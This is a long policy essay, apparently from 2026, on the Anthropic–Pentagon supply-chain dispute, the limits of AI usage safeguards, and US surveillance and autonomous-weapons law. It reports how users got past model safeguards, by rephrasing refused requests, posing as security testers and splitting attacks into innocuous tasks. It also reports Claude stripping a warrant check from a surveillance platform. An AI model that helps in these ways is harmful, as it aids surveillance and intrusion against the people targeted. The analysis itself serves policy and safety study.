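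In September the majority relied on the second statute's broader wording, which also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and held that this does not require malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, explains that the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory issue updates. They also cited past refusals by Claude, even though Anthropic had resolved them. Lin had considered one such incident, in which the ordinary commercial model declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

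The majority excused the lack of a prior hearing because the matter was urgent, with the Iran war beginning within days of the dispute. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but found "no causal connection" between that speech and the designation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, almost certainly arguing that Anthropic did not meet the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that she argued Anthropic did meet it, but that was the majority's conclusion, so the sentence seems to be missing a "not".

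The statutes differ, so the courts could reach different conclusions about the law, but they also disagree about why the government acted. Michael's memo gives each court some support because it blames both Anthropic's terms of service and its statements to the press. If the majority is right, suppliers face a greater risk, because a company that never criticises anyone could still lose its defence business for refusing the terms.

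The ruling also makes limits harder to enforce. A supplier can enforce them only by keeping some control over its product, for example by training the model to refuse or by withholding the next version. The majority treated such control as a reason to exclude the supplier. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

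This is true of many suppliers besides AI companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection is now a supply-chain risk. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns of new uncertainty for contractors.

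On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News coverage up to early December mentioned no decision.

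### The government kept using Claude

Despite the dispute, the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war, which began the day after Trump's order. By 20 November, Michael told CNBC, as reported by Freedom Bunker, the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do.

Civilian agencies were buying more access to Claude. On 27 October Anthropic announced an agreement that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on usage. Anthropic says that about 500 government organisations use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February. Business Today reported these figures, which nobody has independently verified.

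One part of the government was therefore calling Anthropic a security risk while other parts were getting a discount. This weakens the security argument somewhat, although a faulty model would do less harm in an office that drafts letters with Claude than in an army that plans air strikes with it. The agreement also doesn't settle the argument about surveillance, since a civilian police agency may want to monitor the population as much as an army does.

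### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed an agreement with the government for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the orders against Anthropic, and said it had secured red lines of its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Some users uninstalled ChatGPT in protest, as Harris and Cho note. OpenAI and the government later renegotiated some of the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

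The table compares what is publicly known about OpenAI's agreement with what Anthropic wanted.

| Subject | OpenAI's agreement | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | OpenAI says it forbids mass domestic surveillance | Forbid mass surveillance of Americans |
| Autonomous weapons | OpenAI says its technology may not direct them | Forbid lethal autonomous warfare |
| Automated decisions | OpenAI says it excludes high-stakes ones | No separate limit by the end of the talks |
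| Existing law | Allows any use the government deems legal, according to The Intercept | Keep both limits even where the law allows the use |
| Deployment | OpenAI engineers help military users, possibly at combatant commands | Anthropic supplies the model and has no direct view of its use |
| Who judges a breach | Unknown: the government redacted the whole section on oversight | Unclear, though Michael says exceptions needed Anthropic's approval |

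OpenAI's list of limits is slightly longer than Anthropic's, but its agreement may restrict the government less. The Intercept reads the agreement as allowing an agency to analyse location records it has bought, as long as the government considers this legal. OpenAI says the signed agreement includes its restrictions. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the full text.

The Pentagon also wanted models that seldom refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract under which OpenAI would supply models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the final version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says that version was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says no active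 contract with OpenAI contains it. Neither has released the correct version, and the government redacted the corresponding section of the February agreement.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for such models. But OpenAI also says the Pentagon agreed to remove the phrase, which is mild evidence that suppliers can win concessions in private.

OpenAI's engineers may notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. But they are there to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules would presumably stop them from telling the public. The documents released for Google and xAI have no section on oversight, but the government has not yet released the two companies' contracts for classified networks, which may have one.

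### Vague terms and hidden use

Anthropic never agreed to the two uses, so in a narrow sense its limits held. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It is much harder to know whether the Pentagon would have obeyed the limits if it had wanted to use Claude in those ways.

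Limits on use are hard to enforce partly because "mass" surveillance and "fully autonomous" weapons have no agreed definitions. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies' work on "autonomous systems" casts doubt on their supposed red lines. But "autonomous systems" also covers harmless things such as supply drones, so the work does not prove that anyone broke a promise. A more precise limit would be easier to check, such as a contract term requiring a named officer to record a reason for approving each human target before an attack.

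Even a precise limit is hard to enforce if the supplier cannot see how its system is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the defence usage policy as a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the US military had used his company's tools in the strike on the school in Minab.

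If the Pentagon broke a limit, its supplier would therefore probably find out from a journalist, if at all. An independent inspector with a security clearance could in principle read the risk scores on the supplier's behalf, but the government would have to agree to let an outsider see into its operations.

### Substitutes and the cost of refusing

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that by May the Pentagon had agreements for classified systems with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. When one company refuses a use, the government loses that company's product but can still do the same thing with another's. A limit shared by all suppliers would be much stronger, but each supplier would gain business by accepting a use the others refuse. Some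 OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, while their employers signed with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's contract, $200 million over two years, was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in February. The threat to its other customers mattered far more. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with their worries, and it estimated that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

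Anthropic survived this easily. Its revenue rate passed $47 billion in May, and the stock market valued the company at almost $2 trillion in November. Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US store the day after the orders, so the publicity may have helped. But Lin's injunction protected the company from late March, so these figures do not show what the full ban would have done. A smaller supplier that sold mostly to defence contractors would probably have had to give in.

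### The power to withdraw

A supplier that cannot see or prevent a breach can still threaten to stop supplying. This threat is slower and weaker than Michael's memo suggested, because Anthropic could not switch off the models it had delivered. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. A government might try to use the Defense Production Act to make a supplier continue for longer.

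Withdrawal mostly affects a customer's access to the next model. While AI improves quickly, losing that access can matter a great deal to a customer that wants each new model within 30 days of its release, because it is left with an ageing system. When no competitor has anything as good, the threat of withdrawal may be enough to make a government keep to a limit.

A supplier's threat to stop deliveries would be much weaker once the government had an early superintelligent system running on its own computers. If that system could already do everything the government wanted, including improving its own software, the government might not need another delivery.

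## Can technical safeguards enforce a limit on use?

A supplier that cannot rely on a contract or on its power to withdraw can try to build a limit into the product. Developers train models to refuse some requests, run separate programs that check requests and answers, monitor accounts over time, and reserve sensitive abilities for vetted users. These safeguards work fairly well when a member of the public asks for something plainly dangerous, but much less well when a government pursues a forbidden project through requests that look like routine office work.

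| Safeguard | Information it uses | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The current conversation, including files and tools | Whoever holds the model's parameters, since they could train the refusals away |
| Classifiers | Requests, answers and sometimes the model's internal activity | Whoever runs the model |
| Account monitoring | An account's behaviour over weeks or months | The company running the model, its resellers and ideally its rivals |
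| Trusted access | A user's identity and stated purpose | The user, who has to tell the truth and keep the account secure |

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates for the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts that other AI models had written to trick its earlier models into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these prompts, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

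However, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the test left out every other safeguard, but a high refusal rate is not enough on its own.

Classifiers are separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model. At OpenAI, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and blocks it if it does. Another kind of classifier monitors patterns inside the model as it writes, and can pause an answer while a second program checks it. These safeguards depend on whoever runs the model, because a customer who runs it on their own computers can leave them out.

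Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work. The non-profit SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, using biology requests it had sorted into harmful and harmless. About 17% of the harmful ones got through, half the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra also refused nearly 5% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned customers that its checks might stop legitimate work, including some that seems unrelated to cybersecurity.

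### Monitoring accounts

A user can split a harmful project into individually acceptable steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI therefore also looks at what an account does over time. If an account reaches a certain level of risk, the company may review it, switch it to a version of the model that refuses more requests, or ban it. OpenAI calls this "a coarse tool", because security researchers and criminals often do similar things.

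Monitoring also requires help from other companies. Many people use a model through somebody else's app, and OpenAI can tell them apart only if the app's maker labels each person's requests. Someone may also use several companies' models for different parts of a project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who did this. Companies can partly fill these gaps by sharing what they find. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that was producing batches of 50 political posts for fake grassroots campaigns in Kenya.

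The skill an attack required used to be a better clue to who was behind it. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, question the assumption that technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker is. AI can give an amateur much of a professional's skill, so investigators have to rely more on what the account's user is trying to achieve.

### Trusted access

Trusted access means giving a sensitive capability only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Both tiers require identity checks, monitoring and a legal statement about the intended work. Daybreak Blue gives defenders a general-purpose model with looser safeguards for tasks such as finding and repairing flaws. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI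 has trained specifically for security work, including developing attacks for authorised tests.

Many cyber defenders needed a model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading companies' models had been refusing many of their requests. On one internal test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2% with Daybreak Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% through Daybreak Red.

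With Astra, the Blue tier makes a larger difference for some work. Astra normally completes 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, code that shows an attacker could use a flaw, but it completes 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, it fully completes only 3.5% of the advanced requests.

OpenAI introduced this access gradually. When it announced Astra in September, it planned to give the model's full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. The group included the US government, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI would not name the other organisations.

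Vetting users before giving them access cannot guarantee honest use later. OpenAI limits trusted access to work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but it may be hard for the company to confirm who gave permission. Someone could also steal a vetted account, which is presumably why OpenAI began in September to require individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key.

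Trusted access is a particularly weak limit on governments. Identity checks are good at excluding criminals, but a government agency can easily prove who it is and has a real need to defend its networks. It is therefore likely to get the most capable version with the fewest safeguards, even though it is the customer most able to carry out mass surveillance.

If the government runs the model on a classified network, the supplier usually can't monitor accounts, and any classifiers run only as long as the government allows. The model still has its training to refuse certain requests, but the government can ask for a version that refuses less, as the Pentagon did in its negotiations with OpenAI.

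### Why purpose is harder to detect than content

A classifier can look for instructions for making a nerve agent, because they are dangerous whoever asks for them. Mass surveillance involves no comparable content to look for. Suppose someone asks a model to translate 200 social media posts, summarise each one, and match the authors' names against a list. A relief agency might do this to find missing people after a flood, and a secret police force might do it to find people who attended a protest. Each request is harmless on its own, and even the whole series may not show which of the two is asking.

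The best evidence on whether technical safeguards can enforce a limit on use comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers surveillance operations the company stopped between January and July. In one, a Chinese religious affairs office used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of the Falun Gong movement. Claude's work consisted of translating, summarising, drafting and formatting. The office had once needed many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant a single office could produce thousands of investigations a month.

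Claude refused some of the more obvious requests. It declined an Iranian security unit's explicit requests for profiling, but its safeguards let through many of the unit's requests for surveillance software. In a Chinese case, it refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest. The user then rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

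OpenAI's reports describe similar requests. IT Brew reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had banned a user who asked for promotional material and project plans for a tool to monitor social media, purportedly for a government client. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that some accounts banned in 2026 had asked for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". These users stated what the tool was for, but much of the work in a covert operation doesn't reveal its purpose. For example, the accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove links and format data for spreadsheets.

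Sometimes the user lies about the purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

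In that case, trained refusal failed, but monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Anthropic banned the accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. By then the group had already got into some of its targets. Monitoring of this kind needs a pattern to build up, so it tends to stop an operation only after some harm has been done.

Users can also reveal their own misuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators then found online activity consistent with the tactics the user had described, some of it aimed at dissidents abroad.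 A more careful user would not have shared those reports with an American company.

These reports show that the companies can find some state surveillance on their own services, even when most of the individual requests are ordinary. The reports cover only the operations the companies caught, so they cannot show how many went unnoticed.

### Most alarms are false when misuse is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if very few requests are forbidden. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10 million requests, and 100 of them are for a forbidden use. Its classifier detects 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, so it flags 99 forbidden requests and about 50,000 permitted ones.

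- Correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

The classifier flags about 50,100 requests, and only 99 of them, roughly 1 in 500, are forbidden. At five minutes each, a person would need about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work, to review them all. If the company automatically blocked every flagged request, it would also block about 50,000 permitted ones.

Real systems can do better than this. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, refused only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found no single method that made the system answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. In the hypothetical example, a 0.05% refusal rate would mean 5,000 refusals, and at least 98% of them would still be mistakes. A classifier would probably make many more mistakes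 if it had to tell a secret police force's translations from a newspaper's.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another classifier with the same error rates reviewed the 50,100 flags independently, it would keep 98 of the correct ones and 250 of the false alarms, so more than a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct. But if one classifier flags a virologist's question, a similar one probably will too. OpenAI therefore trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

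Judging accounts instead of single requests helps too. With the same classifier, an ordinary user who makes 1,000 harmless requests would set off about five alarms, while someone who makes 1,000 forbidden requests would set off about 990, so a company could easily tell them apart. This advantage disappears if the forbidden project consists of requests that look harmless, because both users would then set off about five alarms.

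### Open-weight models

If a company bans a user, they can switch to an open-weight model and run it privately, with no classifier or account monitoring unless they want it. The model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but the user can remove this behavior with further training. Undoing the effects of filtering its training data would be harder.

For example, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform used models running on local machines, so the ban did not affect it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, also said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that the company had seen other users move to open-source models when its safeguards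 got in their way.

The effect of a supplier's restriction depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that estimate also held for Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight model would match Astra's cyber skills between January and April 2027.

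Both figures are rough. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests, so open-weight models may be further behind than their scores suggest. Success on a set of cyber tasks does not show that a model could attack a well-defended network. Comparisons of released models leave out models that leading companies still use only internally. The gap could also widen if the companies that now publish their best models stopped doing so.

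A delay of four to seven months is valuable if defenders use it to repair software. But it does much less to prevent surveillance, because translating posts and compiling dossiers do not require the latest model. All the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos. A government can probably do this work with an existing open-weight model. Large-scale surveillance would still need a lot of computing power, so some researchers propose checks on the chips.

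### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Trained refusal is the only one of the four safeguards that stays with a model after delivery, so some people want to use it against unlawful orders from the model's owner. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. They warn against "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their user and indifferent to the law. They are especially concerned about governments, where obedient agents could replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. Davidson and his co-authors raise much the same concern.

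Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants the model to have. It prohibits Claude from ever helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Claude should also refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power more generally, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a military version could behave differently.

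Armed forces are unlikely to accept a tool that judges their orders. A commander with 90 seconds to stop a missile has no time to dispute whether the order is lawful. Even rare mistakes would be serious. A model that wrongly refused 0.5% of lawful orders would refuse 50 out of every 10,000, possibly in the middle of a battle. An enemy might also learn what triggers refusals and fake those conditions, for example by painting hospital markings on an ammunition store. The appeals court in Washington has already counted Claude's past refusals against Anthropic.

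Supporters can reply that armies already expect soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders and can still fight. A model could likewise refuse only in clear cases, such as an order to arrest the members of a parliament, and send doubtful ones to a military lawyer. Missile defence could be exempt because there is no time for review and the target is a machine. These rules would answer much of the practical objection, but a leader planning a coup would want a version without the refusals, so outsiders would need a way to check which version the army was using.

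A model that follows the law is a safeguard only if it can recognise when someone is breaking it. An official could tell the model that a list of journalists is a list of terrorists, or split an illegal operation among different agents. The safeguard would work best with agents that know a lot about the operation they are part of, and worst with one that only translates documents.

In the Malian case, the law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, and the platform's designer meant to get around that requirement. At the user's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. A law-following model should have noticed the conflict with Malian law and at least asked why the user wanted the change.

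The principle that a model should follow the law would protect far fewer people in a country whose law permits the surveillance. A Chinese security office could tell the model, perhaps truthfully, that its work was legal. In the United States, a law-following model could analyse purchased location records until Congress closed that legal gap.

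## Does the law separate acceptable from unacceptable uses?

A contract that permits all lawful uses restrains a government only as much as the law does. American law limits how agencies obtain information about people much more than it limits what they do with it afterwards. The most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, and Europe's main AI laws leave out defence and most national security work.

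### Records that people give to companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant to enter a home or open a letter. Under what lawyers call the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in the 1970s, people lose most of this protection for information they hand to someone else. *United States v. Miller* (1976) let investigators obtain a man's bank records without a warrant, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) did the same for the phone numbers a man had dialled. The Court reasoned that customers who share information with a company take the risk that the company will pass it on.

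The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone companies. The Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of such records, partly because the records reveal a lot about a person's life and make tracking people cheap.

Phone apps also collect locations, which data brokers sell. None of these cases concerned the purchase of such data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys. Critics call such purchases an end-run around the Constitution, according to Newsmax's *Trump Urges Extending Foreign Surveillance Program Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026). In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for these purchases, but the Senate never voted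 on it.

Governments, unlike advertisers, can arrest people, and the Fourth Amendment exists because of that power. This is a reason to forbid agencies to buy what any advertiser can buy, even though agencies can argue that such a ban would be odd.

Some laws do restrict what agencies do with information they already have. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their right to free speech, which seems to rule out a list of everyone who criticises the president. But the Act exempts records relevant to authorised law enforcement, and an agency that wanted such a list would probably say it was investigating threats.

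### Section 702 and its lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the calls, texts and emails of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. They had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, up from almost 292,000 a year earlier. When an American exchanges messages with a target, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a judge's approval.

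Members of both parties have wanted a warrant requirement for almost two decades. Intelligence officials argue that a second approval makes no sense for messages they have already collected lawfully. In KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), a former general counsel of the National Security Agency warns against requiring one in matters as important as terrorism or espionage.

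The FBI's record supports their case. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, cites a surveillance court's finding that the FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for protesters and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. A federal judge in Brooklyn has since ruled that the FBI violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, though she let prosecutors use the evidence. Agencies reported only 7,724 searches likely to identify an American in 2025, but a critic quoted by Newsmax says this total is incomplete.

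Section 702 lapsed in mid-June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. In April the House had passed a bill to extend it until 2029. The bill required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and set criminal penalties for knowing violations, but it did not require a warrant. The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Democrats also refused to extend the authority after President Trump chose a housing official, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*.

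Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that, despite the lapse, existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection.

Supporters want to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to lead the House intelligence committee, favours renewing it early because he expects a "very different 702" next year, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Reform groups object that this would avoid a separate vote on warrants.

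Even a warrant requirement might not cover the most powerful use of AI on this collection. The statute describes a query as using search terms, such as an American's name, to retrieve messages. If a model processed the whole collection and flagged certain Americans as suspicious, nobody would have entered a name. A court might treat this as a search of everyone in the database, but Congress would do better to settle the point in the statute than to wait for a lawsuit.

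### The cost of reading everything

Amodei warned that an AI system could go through recordings of every public conversation. To see what that might cost, suppose an agency had a transcript of everything that everyone in the United States said aloud in a day and wanted a short note on each person. The calculation below assumes:

- 340 million people
- 15,000 spoken words per person per day, close to what studies with portable recorders have found
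- three words for every four tokens, or 20,000 tokens per person per day
- a note of 200 tokens on each person
- $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, Google's 2025 list prices for its small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The model would read 6.8 trillion tokens a day and write 68 billion:

6,800,000 × $0.10 + 68,000 × $0.40 = $707,200 a day

That is about $258 million a year, or 76 cents per person. The table also shows the cost with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at its 2025 list prices of $1 and $5, and the cost of reading 1,500 words of written messages per person instead of speech.

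| What the agency reads | Small model, per year | Stronger model, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything people say aloud | $258 million | $2.6 billion |
| 1,500 words of messages per person per day | $35 million | $372 million |

Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of 1% of the $1.15 trillion in defence spending in the House bill that MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes. People reading at 250 words a minute would need an hour for each resident's speech, so the agency would need 42.5 million full-time readers.

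A published figure for a different task is similar. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to identify an anonymous forum user. At that price, one attempt for each of 340 million people would cost $340 million to $1.4 billion.

The calculation leaves out recording and transcribing the speech, which would be much harder than analysing it. If a cheap model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, investigators would have 340,000 false leads a day. That would be a serious problem for an agency looking for terrorists, but less of a problem for a government that mainly wanted to frighten people.

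Messages, purchases and locations are different because companies already record them. An agency could buy location records, read public posts, store street camera footage, and keep Americans' messages it collected while watching foreigners. Each of these steps can be lawful. If a model then combines the results under each person's name, the agency has a file on everyone without suspecting anyone, which is what most people mean by mass surveillance.

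An official who takes "mass surveillance" to mean illegal wiretapping could sincerely deny that this qualifies. The Pentagon could therefore say it did not intend to conduct mass domestic surveillance and still insist on being allowed all lawful uses.

Courts might eventually object, because the reasoning in *Carpenter* about records that are cheap to collect and reveal a lot applies at least as well to an AI-written file on a person's whole life. But someone has to bring the case, and people rarely know that an agency has watched them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

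### What the Pentagon's weapons directive requires

The laws of war already bind anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. They forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and any attack that a commander expects to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. These rules concern whom an attack harms and do not require a person to choose each target.

The main American rule about human involvement is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous weapons and weapons with less autonomy. It has three main requirements:

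- **Human judgement.** Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- **Testing.** The armed forces must check that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
- **Senior review.** Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it, unless it is exempt.

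As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael is one of the officials who approve development. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The exemptions cover much of what Michael worries about. Weapons that defend a base or ship against very fast or very numerous attacks do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them. His example of a 90-second missile defence could probably qualify for this exemption. His example of a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep might need the review if nobody supervised it, but the directive would not forbid it.

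The directive does not forbid any weapon simply for being autonomous, even one that targets people. It also does not define "appropriate". The United States told other governments in 2018 that human judgement need not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander might therefore exercise judgement by deciding to release a swarm of drones over a certain area for six hours, and leave every later choice to the drones.

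Other allies use different words. Britain's policy refers to "meaningful human control" and NATO's to appropriate "judgment and care", according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. Meaningful control sounds stricter than appropriate judgment, but neither phrase specifies how much checking is required.

Outsiders also cannot tell how strict the reviews are. By March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, no weapon had been required to go through a review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes an official as saying that the process had since begun but the details were classified.

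### Revisions in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the new text envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The same chapter warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

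A presidential memorandum of 5 June then ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The requirements above come from the 2023 version.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, fearing that a rushed update to the directive could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Hegseth could make either change on his own because the directive, like the rule that people select Maven's targets, is only policy.

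An update could also make the directive stricter. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted this, a platform such as Maven might need the same kind of review as a drone. Under a narrower definition, the department could review the drone without reviewing the software that directs it.

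The department is meanwhile planning for more autonomous weapons. A 3 December memo set milestones for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, although support in Congress was uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### What Congress might enact

The defence bill for 2027 could put much of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch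 a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets.

The bill largely endorses autonomous weapons rather than banning them, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so much would still depend on what officials considered appropriate.

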